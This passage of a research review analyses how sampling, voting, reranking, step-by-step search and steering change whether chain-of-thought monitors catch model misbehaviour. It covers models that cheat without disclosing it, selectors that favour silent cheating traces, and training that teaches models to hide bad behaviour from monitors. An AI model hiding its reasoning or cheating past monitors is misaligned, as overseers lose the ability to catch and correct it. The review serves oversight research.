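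Some misses happen simply because the evidence isn't in the transcript. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on transcripts constructed so that no reader could tell from a single one whether a violation had occurred. All nine did no better than chance. All six models that were given a second run for comparison and an explicit rule for using it were right every time. When cheating leaves no sign in the trace, another reader of the same trace is of little use, but the code or a second run might show whether it occurred.

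The separate monitor has to score unselected traces as well as selected ones, because monitors can differ in how they score the same traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and they rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the traces faithful. A researcher who used one monitor before selection and another afterwards could mistake a difference of that size between monitors for an effect of selection.

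### Recall or the undetected rate

These selection methods rank very differently by recall than by undetected rate. The table also includes the selector that merely rejects open cheats and one that prefers them.

| Selection method | Outputs that cheat | Recall | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 55% | 4.5% |
| Any cheat wins (Case A) | 57.0% | 55% | 25.6% |
| Silent cheats win, open cheats lose (Case B) | 33.7% | 20% | 26.9% |
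| Redraw if flagged, same monitor (Case C) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Redraw if flagged, separate monitor (Case C) | 5.0% | 27.8% | 3.6% |
| Reject open cheats only | 5.3% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Open cheats win, silent cheats lose | 33.7% | 90% | 3.4% |

The last row comes from a reward that Fu and colleagues used in training. A response earned the most when an influence planted in the prompt affected it and the trace disclosed that influence, nothing when neither happened, and a penalty when only one did. A selector that ranked responses the same way would prefer disclosed cheating to honest work, and honest work to undisclosed cheating. Recall would look excellent and the undetected rate would fall, but the model would cheat more than three times as often. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone stops the flagged outputs.

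Guan and colleagues use a score, recall times specificity, that suits comparisons between models because it ignores how often each one misbehaves. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about their measure, defends it for this reason. But the score is 0.52 both before selection and in Case A, where the selector looks only at the answer and undetected cheating rises nearly sixfold. The score therefore fails to measure the harm that selection does in this case.

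The undetected rate has the opposite weakness. Rejecting open cheats improves it slightly by lowering it, even though the monitor now catches one cheat in five instead of more than half. If the model later began to cheat more often, the developer would be much less likely to notice.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues report both quantities for training in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They set a lie detector to catch 99% of lies, then used it in training. Afterwards, 14% of the largest model's responses were undetected lies. The share of responses that are undetected lies can't exceed one minus recall, so the detector's recall on that model's responses was at most 86%. The same arithmetic applies to selection, which is a reason to measure recall again on the outputs a selector delivers.

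## Evidence from voting and reranking

Few experiments have drawn several traces from a model with fixed weights and examined the traces as well as the answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) is the most direct. It tests whether majority voting (returning the answer that most traces reach) is associated with more faithful reasoning, but its most striking result is probably a measurement error.

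### One, five and twenty samples

Mehta tested four models on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each model attempted every problem with 1, 5 and 20 independent traces, and Mehta took the most common answer as the model's final answer. To measure faithfulness, Mehta also asked the model for just the number, without an explanation. A trace scored 0 if its answer matched this early answer, on the grounds that the model had not needed the reasoning, and 1 if the answers differed.

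| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 samples | Faithfulness, 1 sample | Faithfulness, 5 samples | Faithfulness, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.540 (0.50–0.58) | 0.510 (0.47–0.55) | 0.499 (0.46–0.54) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.270 (0.23–0.31) | 0.891 (0.85–0.93) | 0.661 (0.62–0.70) |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.440 (0.40–0.48) | 0.476 (0.43–0.52) | 0.541 (0.50–0.58) |
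| Gemini-3-flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.260 (0.22–0.30) | 0.212 (0.17–0.26) | 0.217 (0.18–0.26) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Those for accuracy are wide, for example 69% to 86% for GPT-5.2 with one sample and 84% to 95% with five. GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was the only statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.031), and its gain with 20 was smaller. For faithfulness, only Claude's two increases and DeepSeek's increase at 20 samples were significant. DeepSeek's increase (p = 0.018) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight changes at once.

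At face value, voting made Claude's reasoning far more faithful and its answers slightly worse. Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks", second-guessing correct answers when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. But Claude writes each trace independently, with no information about how many others the system will request, so asking for five can't make any one of them more hesitant.

### What the probe counts as faithful

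The probe tests whether the written reasoning changed the answer, and a mistake can do that as easily as sound reasoning. In one of Mehta's examples, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes, and so earns $10. Five traces gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If the model outputs 10 when asked for only the number, the three wrong traces count as faithful and the two right ones as unfaithful, so the score of 0.6 comes entirely from errors. Mehta acknowledges that a trace can pass the probe while containing logical errors.

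The score also depends on how much the model can do without writing. DeepSeek's answers from single traces were right 98% of the time and differed from its early answers 44% of the time, so the early answers must have been right on 54% to 58% of problems. If DeepSeek became better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, its faithfulness score would fall even if its traces were as informative as before. The probe is therefore closer to a test of whether the model needs the trace. Bürger and colleagues found that even necessary traces can omit something that influenced the answer.

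Other measures of faithfulness can disagree widely too, by 43 percentage points for one kind of hint in *Lie to Me* (2026).

### Why the number of samples should not matter

Mehta describes running the probe on every trace, and defines the score as the share of traces in which reasoning changed the answer. If Fᵢ is the score of trace i, then

E[(F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n] = E[F₁]

because every trace comes from the same model and prompt. Drawing more traces makes the average more precise but does not change its expected value. A study of mathematics in ten languages by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, contains a good illustration. When the researchers picked one trace at random from pools of 4, 8, 16 and 32, one model's accuracy was 24.7%, 24.3%, 24.1% and 24.4%. Claude's faithfulness score should have been about as stable.

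The score could depend on n if Mehta had scored only the winning answers, because voting favours common ones. Suppose 60% of traces reach one answer and 40% reach another. A vote of five traces returns the rarer answer only 32% of the time. If the early answer is the common one, measured faithfulness falls from 0.40 with a single trace to 0.32 with the vote. If the early answer is the rarer one, it rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Selection would change which answers win without making the traces any more or less revealing.

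Even so, this reading can't explain Claude's jump, because it implies inconsistent accuracies for the early answer. Claude's single traces were right on 78 problems and differed from the early answer on 27, so the early answer was right on at least 51, more than half of the problems. With five samples, the winning answers were right 74.3% of the time and, on this reading, matched the early answer 10.9% of the time. Where the two differed, the early answer could be right only if the winning answer was wrong, so it was right on at most 10.9% + 25.7%, or 36.6%, of problems. The early answer's accuracy should be similar in both conditions, because it does not depend on how many traces the system draws and Mehta requested it at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

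Other figures in the paper also look wrong:

- A share of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 74, since Claude lost 18 of the problems it had first solved and gained 14 others.
- The one-sample faithfulness intervals extend about 0.04 in each direction, but 100 yes-or-no results would give 0.09 or 0.10.
- The effect size for Claude's jump is 2.73 standard deviations, but the largest possible value is about 2.0 when every one-sample score is 0 or 1.
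- The reported total of 26 model calls per problem covers the 1 + 5 + 20 traces and leaves none for the probe.

A fault in collecting or scoring the answers seems much more likely than a change in Claude's reasoning. For example, the score would have jumped like this if some requests for an early answer had failed and the program had counted each missing answer as a different one. Mehta has released the code and data, so other researchers can check. The nearly flat scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini don't show that voting is harmless either, because an average over all traces should stay flat regardless of how voting affects the selected ones.

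### When traces agree on a wrong answer

Claude's drop in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.581), but voting can lower accuracy, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for small models on hard science problems. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. In the example with two answers, if the rarer one is right, a vote of five lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. The study also tested two signals that take little compute to measure, agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about its next token, but neither identified which problems would benefit from voting.

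Agreement between samples may be especially misleading in reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept each model's weights fixed and switched only its reasoning mode on or off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A reviewer who sees five traces reach the same answer should therefore not treat them as five separate confirmations.

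Some systems weight the votes to try to correct for this. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting each trace off partway, having the model write the rest again, and giving more weight to answers that recur. This typically matched the plateau accuracy of plain voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and found none in which weighting was reliably more accurate than plain voting. Both findings can be true, because weighting can save tokens without improving accuracy.

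Neither study measured how weighting affects the evidence in a trace. If the model reaches the same answer however it continues its reasoning, the later part of the trace probably had little effect on that answer. A system that chose which trace to show a monitor by how often its answer recurred might therefore favour traces whose later reasoning mattered less.

### Reranking by the text of the trace

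Reranking directly changes what a monitor reads because it selects a particular trace, whereas voting selects an answer. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector designed to choose faithful reasoning. It splits a trace at some step and has a model write another continuation with a deliberate error. The model then judges whether the original or the corrupted continuation follows better from the shared beginning. Because a model wrote both, a bias towards model-written text should affect them about equally.

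The trace's faithfulness score is the share of these comparisons that the original wins. FACT-E multiplies this score by a consistency score, which reflects how confidently the model judges, over three attempts, that the trace leads to the right answer. It then selects the trace with the highest product.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 78.7% with an ordinary chain of thought, 82.8% with majority voting and 86.6% with FACT-E. A version of FACT-E that uses less compute by checking only a few split points beat majority voting in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. With five of the selected traces in the prompt as worked examples, an old ChatGPT model's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 49.6% to 63.4%.

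These are gains in accuracy, and no independent measure confirmed that the selected traces were more faithful. FACT-E also uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the steps are correct and follow from one another. A trace that never mentioned the professor and argued smoothly for option D could score well. Honestly mentioning the professor might lower the score, because the professor's opinion is not a step in a chemical argument. FACT-E could then favor traces that omit the information a monitor needs.

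Ki and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the traces they selected. For each problem, they drew 32 traces and chose the one that scored highest on a given feature. One feature was direct utility, the share of steps that contribute directly to the final answer. Another was the share of steps that express confusion, re-evaluate earlier work or propose a new plan. GPT-4o labelled the steps. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

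| Model | Random trace | Highest direct utility | Most steps | Most uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 18.3% | 24.6% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 24.4% | 35.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.7% | 48.9% | 36.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 51.2% | 39.0% | 38.3% |

Selecting by direct utility added between 5 and 11 percentage points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Ki and colleagues used the same 60 problems to choose the features and to test them. On an easier set of problems, selecting by most features did little better than selecting at random.

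Ki and colleagues found that choosing the trace with the most steps or the most uncertainty made all four models less accurate. This gives developers who want right answers some reason to prefer short, confident traces, though the study did not test that preference. Chua and Evans found that when two traces reached the same answer, the one that left out the cue was usually shorter. A scorer designed only for accuracy could therefore unintentionally remove evidence of hidden influences. This is still a hypothesis, because the two findings come from different models and tasks.

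### Reranking by confidence

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) did have a separate judge rate the selected traces. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks and measured each trace's confidence by the average probability of its least likely tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rated the most confident trace and a random one from the rest for internal consistency, flow, usefulness and factual accuracy, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

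Selection by confidence improved reasoning in four models and worsened it in five. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.076 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces to a loss of 0.134 for Phi-4-Reasoning. A second judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar ratings (a correlation of 0.825 across traces).

Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces often contained a short, correct solution followed by thousands of characters of repetition. The repeated words were so predictable that they raised the confidence score. Yet the most confident tenth of traces reached the right answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for all traces. A developer who checked only accuracy would have thought selection was working well.

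Selection can improve the answers and damage the text of the traces even when the weights are fixed. The repetition lowered the quality of the traces, but a monitor could still read the solution that came before it. The judge's rubric includes "faithfulness", but only in the sense of internal consistency, so the results don't show whether selection made the traces reveal more or less about what determined the answer.

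### Reading all the samples

A monitor could read every trace the system draws. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measures the chance that at least one of k traces mentions a hint that changed the answer, which is close to the benefit of reading them all. The researchers drew 128 responses per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was a black square or hidden in metadata, extra traces made little difference for any of the three models.

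The researchers take the rise as a sign that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They argue that if models acknowledged hints only at random, the chance of at least one mention would grow similarly for every kind of hint. But different base rates could explain the contrast between hints. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 89%. If each has a 0.2% chance, it is only 3%.

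The figure of 0.9 may also be too high. In a check against human labels, only 36% of the traces that the judge model flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and false flags accumulate as the number of traces grows. Still, when a model mentions a hint only occasionally, a monitor has more chances to find the mention by reading all the traces than by reading one chosen at random, which is no better than reading a single sample.

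No published experiment appears to have measured how a reasoning monitor's recall changes with n. *Monitorability Is Trainable* comes close by reporting the lowest monitorability score among four traces per question, which is the score that would result from always selecting the least revealing trace. But it compares differently trained models and keeps n fixed at four. Wachi and colleagues did vary n, but they applied their safety filter to responses rather than reasoning.

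The compute needed for sampling does not explain the gap. Bürger and colleagues estimated that their method would need about 23 million traces from an 8-billion-parameter model for one medical dataset, which would take roughly 1,000 GPU hours. At that rate, drawing 64 traces for each of 500 questions would take less than two hours on one GPU, not counting the time to run the scorers and monitors.

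## Step-by-step search and guided decoding

Step-by-step search and guided decoding change a trace while the model is writing it, unlike voting and reranking, which leave each finished trace unchanged.

### How the search works

The most common form is step-level beam search, where a step is usually a line or a paragraph of reasoning. For example, the system might compare 16 candidates at a time and keep four (the "beam").

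1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. A scorer rates each one.
3. The system keeps the four with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The model continues each of the four in four different ways, which makes 16 longer candidates.
5. The system scores, prunes and continues again until the surviving traces reach an answer.

One common scorer is a process reward model, which predicts whether the reasoning so far is correct. Another is an outcome value model, which predicts whether the reasoning will end in the right answer. Both score reasoning before there is an answer to check, and their mistakes are permanent because this kind of search never returns to a line of reasoning it has dropped.

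### Why search presses harder than best-of-n

Take the simplest version, in which the model writes four continuations of each step and the system keeps one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) bounds the KL divergence by multiplying the best-of-n limit for a single choice by the number of choices. Over 20 steps,

KL divergence ≤ 20 × (ln 4 − 3/4) = 12.7 nats

The limit for best-of-8 is 1.2 nats, and best-of-n would need about 900,000 samples to reach 12.7. Yet the search generates only about as much text as four complete traces. The true divergence may be well below the limit, for example if the four continuations are often identical. Shorter steps and more candidates per step raise the limit. For blocks of 16 tokens, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates limits of 9.4 nats with four candidates per block and 27.7 with 16.

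Beirami and colleagues explain the difference by noting that choosing block by block in effect scores exponentially many complete texts. Four options at each of 20 steps make 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible paths. Selection can therefore make any one trace at most 4²⁰ times as likely, compared with at most 4 times under best-of-4.

This matters for concealment. Suppose a model cheats over 20 steps, and each step has an even chance of giving nothing away, whatever the earlier steps contain. A trace that gives nothing away at any step then turns up about once in a million samples. Best-of-4 could raise that to four in a million at most. A search that always preferred an uninformative continuation would find one among four candidates 15 times out of 16, so it would complete a fully silent trace 28% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

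Search is useful for the same reason. A model that gets each step right half the time may also have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct 20-step solution. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantees for best-of-n can weaken exponentially as solutions get longer, while those for a form of beam search weaken much more slowly. This search prunes by the model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only for the final choice. It needs the beginning of the right solution to be more probable than any rival beginning. The paper gives a case where this condition fails and a beam of one drops the right solution at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

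A single step that is hard to disguise still gives considerable protection. If the cheating has to pass through one step that reveals it 999 times in 1,000, the chance that at least one of four candidates for that step fails to reveal it is only 0.4%. The cheating can't go unrevealed in the whole trace more often than that. This is the necessity argument again, and under search it depends on the most revealing step rather than on the length of the trace.

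Unlike best-of-n, search also affects the reasoning itself, because the model bases each new step on the earlier steps that the scorer selected. If the scorer repeatedly rejects steps that mention a trick, the model continues from text that never mentions it.

### How dead ends outscore good reasoning

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse what happens when the scorer makes mistakes. They call a partial solution viable if it can still lead to the right answer. The rest are dead ends. They model the scorer as

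score = true value + bias + noise

The bias has a fixed maximum size. The noise is independent for each candidate and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Both the maximum bias and σ stay the same or shrink at later steps, when the answer is closer and easier to predict.

A search that keeps only the top candidate goes wrong whenever the best-scoring dead end beats every viable candidate. One way for this to happen is that all the viable candidates score below some level while at least one dead end scores above it. This gives a minimum for the probability of keeping a dead end:

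P(dead end) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D]

Here V is the number of viable candidates and D is the number of dead ends. Γ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any dead end before noise, λ sets the level, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The inequality holds for every λ, so one can choose the λ that gives the highest lower bound.

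The winner's curse also occurs within a single step. Suppose only one candidate is viable, and its true value is 2σ above that of every dead end. It loses 8% of the time against one dead end, 18% against three, and about 40% against 15, although the scorer is equally accurate in each case. The theorem's lower bound for the last case is only 20%, so it is conservative.

A larger pool therefore makes the model more likely to write at least one viable continuation, but it also adds dead ends that might score highest by luck. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model writes something viable, so a weak model gets less help from the same scorer. Keeping several candidates instead of one reduces the risk of losing every viable continuation but doesn't remove it, because dead ends would then have to fill the whole beam.

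The chance of making at least one irreversible mistake also grows with the depth of the search. If each step carries a 5% risk of dropping every viable candidate, a 20-step search fails 64% of the time. Joo and Klabjan's theorem shows this growth while assuming that the errors themselves do not grow. It therefore doesn't quite support their abstract, which describes dead ends as becoming more likely to receive spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper.

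### Allowing for errors in the score

Joo and Klabjan's remedy leaves both the model and the scorer unchanged. Instead of keeping the candidates with the highest scores, the system chooses the set that maximises

total score − B × √(sum of similarities within the set)

The sum includes each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. B reflects how wrong the scorer could be. The assumption behind the penalty is that the scorer makes similar errors on similar candidates, so it could be wrong about a whole beam of near-copies at once. The penalty is 2B for two identical candidates and 1.41B for two unrelated ones. Near-copies can still be selected, but only if their combined score is higher by about 0.59B.

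They tested this "maximin" search with two small models, one process reward model and four sets of mathematics problems. It was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. They report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary search guided by the same scorer. Relative gains look large when the starting accuracy is low. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, for example, a rise in accuracy from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. The averages calculated from their results table are smaller, between 3% and 28% depending on the model and the number of candidates. Absolute changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 7.8.

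A test with added noise supports the explanation more directly. On 100 problems, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by 12.7% for ordinary search but only 1.4% for maximin search.

### When more search finds fewer solutions

The theory predicts that search will lose its advantage as it grows, and Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this in practice. They compared search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions is right.

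On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was behind when each produced 16, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, a harder set, it was nearly 30 points behind at 32. Search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates for every one it kept. Search with an outcome value model showed the same pattern, falling about 10 points behind on GSM8K and 20 on MATH.

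The scorer was the main cause. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with an outcome value model, the generating model had written at least one viable continuation at some step, but the system had discarded all the viable ones. This was worse on hard questions and on types of question missing from the scorer's training. Sampling candidates at random, weighted by score, made the system more likely to keep a viable continuation.

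Coverage overstates the damage for a system that returns only one answer, because independent solutions vary more than solutions that share a beginning, and that variety raises coverage without necessarily improving the final choice. The models were also small and are now old. The result is best read as evidence that pruning with a scorer good enough to improve one trace can still remove most of the useful variety from a set of 32.

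Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) show in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that whether search improves accuracy depends on how candidates are scored. They ran the same search on three models of about 7 billion parameters, with up to 16 candidates per step. Scoring with a process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Scoring with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, made no difference for one model and lowered accuracy for the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

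They also derive a formula for the largest useful pool of candidates, assuming that one candidate is right and the rest are equally wrong:

largest useful pool = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

Δ is the difference in true quality and σ is the noise in the scores. The formula gives about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ. With that many candidates, the best wrong one is expected to score about as well as the right one, but search can still work in larger pools. In the example with one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, the pool is twice the formula's limit, and search still picks the viable one about 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice.

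As with best-of-n, independent noise of equal size in the scores makes search less effective but not worse than no search. Perplexity made two models worse than single sampling, which requires a scorer that systematically gives higher scores to some kind of wrong reasoning. Such a bias matters more for monitoring than noise does, because it could also affect how much the selected traces reveal.

### What a step scorer would have to prefer

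These studies measured correct answers, not monitorability. Their results would carry over only if what they found about dead ends also held for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The model would have to write both revealing and unrevealing continuations at the same point, and the scorer would have to score the unrevealing ones higher. The scorer would also have to let cheating compete with honest work, as Case B assumes, and the monitor would have to see only the surviving trace. A monitor that also read the dropped branches might find the cheating in one of them, although that would show only that the model had considered it.

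The preference need not be strong. Suppose a cheating trace has ten steps, each of which is uninformative 80% of the time. The whole trace then gives nothing away 11% of the time. If search raises the figure for each step to 90%, the share of silent traces rises to 35%. (These numbers are also invented.)

Tests of existing scorers are mixed on whether such a preference is likely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) altered mathematical solutions and measured how the scores from two process reward models changed. Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity usually moved the score by less than 0.1. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that neither scorer strongly favors bland wording. But search ranks candidates by score, so even a small difference can decide between two close candidates.

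The same scorers were less reliable about content. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's barely changed. When they inserted false assumptions, Qwen's score fell sharply in some cases but barely changed in many others. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five scorers on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using changes that didn't affect correctness. Some scorers were most sensitive to the position of a step, and others to padding with extra steps. Both studies covered only mathematics, and neither included a step in which the model admits to cheating.

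The most suggestive evidence comes from an older paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024). Under strong search against a process reward model, some solutions ended in repetitive steps that carried little information. Others shrank to just one or two steps, which leaves a monitor very little to read. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it shows that search can produce such solutions but not how often it does.

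The same study found that beam search got worse with larger budgets on easy problems but kept beating best-of-n on moderately hard ones. A developer who tests only average accuracy could miss the decline on easy problems.

### Making a model reason in one language

Guided decoding can directly change how readable a reasoning trace is. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often mixes Chinese and English. When it answered MATH500 problems in Chinese, 77% of its traces switched language, averaging about seven switches per problem. In one example, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends in the English word "undefined", which takes one token. Either Chinese equivalent takes two tokens and is more ambiguous.

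To force the model to reason only in Chinese, the researchers masked all English tokens at each decoding step, and the model wrote the most probable token that remained. It could still use mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85% (p = 0.0017).

The constraint had the opposite effect on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, where Chinese-only reasoning was more accurate than the model's usual mixture of Chinese and English. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at such problems in Chinese, because its training data contains them mostly in Chinese, but tends to switch to English anyway.

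They then tried to allow only beneficial switches. They took points where the model had switched or plausibly might have, and completed the solution both with and without the switch. A switch counted as beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise. Most switches were neutral.

They used these labels to train a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. The probe also receives the direction of the switch, whether the model made it naturally, and how evenly the model's predictions are divided between the two languages. During decoding, it blocks switches it predicts will be harmful and forces ones it predicts will help. The reasoning model's weights do not change.

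The probe raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the problems. The larger gain was on Gaokao Cloze, where the simple mask had also helped. Both gains are fragile. Each Gaokao test split had about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one more correct answer per split.

The mask makes the reasoning easier to read for someone who knows only Chinese, but it lowers accuracy on MATH500, though not on Gaokao Cloze. The probe can raise accuracy while making the reasoning harder for that reader to follow. On Gaokao Cloze, about two-thirds of its interventions promoted English, so it gained accuracy partly by mixing the languages more. A developer who cares about both legibility and accuracy has to measure the tradeoff between them on each kind of task.

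Using a mask to keep a trace in one language may not help a monitor that reads both Chinese and English. Most current language models read both well, so a mixed trace is mainly an obstacle to human reviewers, much like the French account in Guan and colleagues' example. A mask also can't make a model disclose anything.

The drop on MATH500 is one encouraging sign for monitors, because it suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answers on at least some problems. If the reasoning had played no part, banning some of its words should not have changed the answers. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard masking may hurt performance simply by adding a constraint.

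### Constraints on answers and on reasoning

Whether masking damages a model depends on what it masks. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't lower accuracy if the reasoning is already fixed and the mask applies only to the answer, provided that the right answer satisfies the constraint. In that case,

P(right answer with mask) = P(right answer) / Z

where Z multiplies together, for each token of the right answer, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that point. Z can't exceed one. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and puts 10% of its probability on text that breaks the required format, the mask raises its accuracy to 80/90, or 89%.

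In experiments with open models of up to 27 billion parameters, most of the apparent damage from masking came from differences in the prompt and the requested format. When those were held equal, accuracy with masking was as good as or better than without it. Such a mask also should not affect a monitor that reads the trace, because the trace is complete before the mask applies.

The proof doesn't extend to constraints on the reasoning, such as Li and colleagues' language mask. Such constraints can remove good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones, so the effect depends on the constraint. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), forcing a model to criticise its own work in a fixed structure reduced accuracy from 50% to 38%, though the result was just short of conventional significance (p = 0.059). A fixed structure would make it easier for someone monitoring the model to find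 each kind of information, but the model can fill in every field without giving the real reason for its answer. None of these experiments measured faithfulness.

### Steering a model towards disclosure

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a different kind of guidance, activation steering. This method adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it writes each token. It leaves the weights unchanged but alters the computation behind each token, rather than ruling tokens out. The experiment used steering to make models acknowledge cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion. One version of the vector was the average internal state in traces that mentioned the cue minus the average in traces that ignored it.

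The clearest success was with Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, with the professor as the cue.

| Gemma-3 12B on MMLU | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention the cue | 62% | 89% |
| Answers that match the cue | 32% | 35% |
| Share of matching answers whose trace omits the cue | 31% | 5% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all responses that chose the professor's option without mentioning the professor, which is close to an undetected rate. This share fell from about 10% to about 2%. Accuracy also fell by 7 percentage points, so disclosure involved a tradeoff here too.

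The effect was much weaker on GPQA, where the share of matching answers that omitted the cue fell only from 48% to 42% for the same model, averaged over four kinds of cue. Steering barely changed how often two smaller models mentioned those cues. When steering worked, a vector built from one kind of cue worked about as well on another, which suggests that it affected something more general than how often the model mentions professors.

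A trace can mention a cue without reporting that it influenced the answer. Some of the new mentions could also be false confessions, because the researchers kept questions on which the cue may have changed nothing. A monitor that flagged every mention would then raise more false alarms, and the study does not measure specificity. It also relies on a single judge model that nobody had checked against human labels. Still, the experiment shows that guidance with fixed weights can make a trace reveal more in at least one model. The np ceiling does not apply to steering, because steering changes how likely each token is instead of choosing among finished samples. A vector with the opposite effect might therefore suppress disclosure just as easily, but the reported tests covered only steering towards disclosure.

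## Whether findings from training carry over

Most evidence that optimization makes reasoning harder to monitor comes from training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) recounts that training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning has led them to keep misbehaving while hiding it from the monitor. Such a result may carry over to selecting among reasoning traces at inference time if it required only that some traces score better than others, but not if the model had to learn something, because selection leaves the weights fixed.

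### Pressure on the output that reaches the trace

Drori and colleagues show that training can produce traces that hide bad behaviour even when, as a safeguard, the monitor used in training sees only the model's outputs. They describe two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking traces. Second, because the model bases its output on the trace before it, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the trace. Drori and colleagues introduced a countermeasure for each problem, and these gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

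Generalization requires learning, so selection with fixed weights can't cause it. The effect of word order requires none. Suppose half of a model's traces look safe, and the output passes an output monitor 90% of the time after a safe-looking trace and 60% of the time after any other. Of the outputs that pass, 60% then have safe-looking traces. A system that redraws until an output passes will deliver more safe-looking traces than the model writes, although nothing has scored the traces. (These numbers are invented.)

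With fixed weights, the shift doesn't grow, because each request starts from 50% again. If a developer trained the model on the passing samples, the next round would start from 60%. The shift is harmless if the outputs after safe-looking traces really are better, and it harms monitoring only if the output monitor passes bad outputs whose traces look safe.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, left monitors out of the training altogether. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with a true reward that matched the instructions and a misspecified reward that did not:

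- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit and the misspecified reward paid only for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the misspecified reward paid for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
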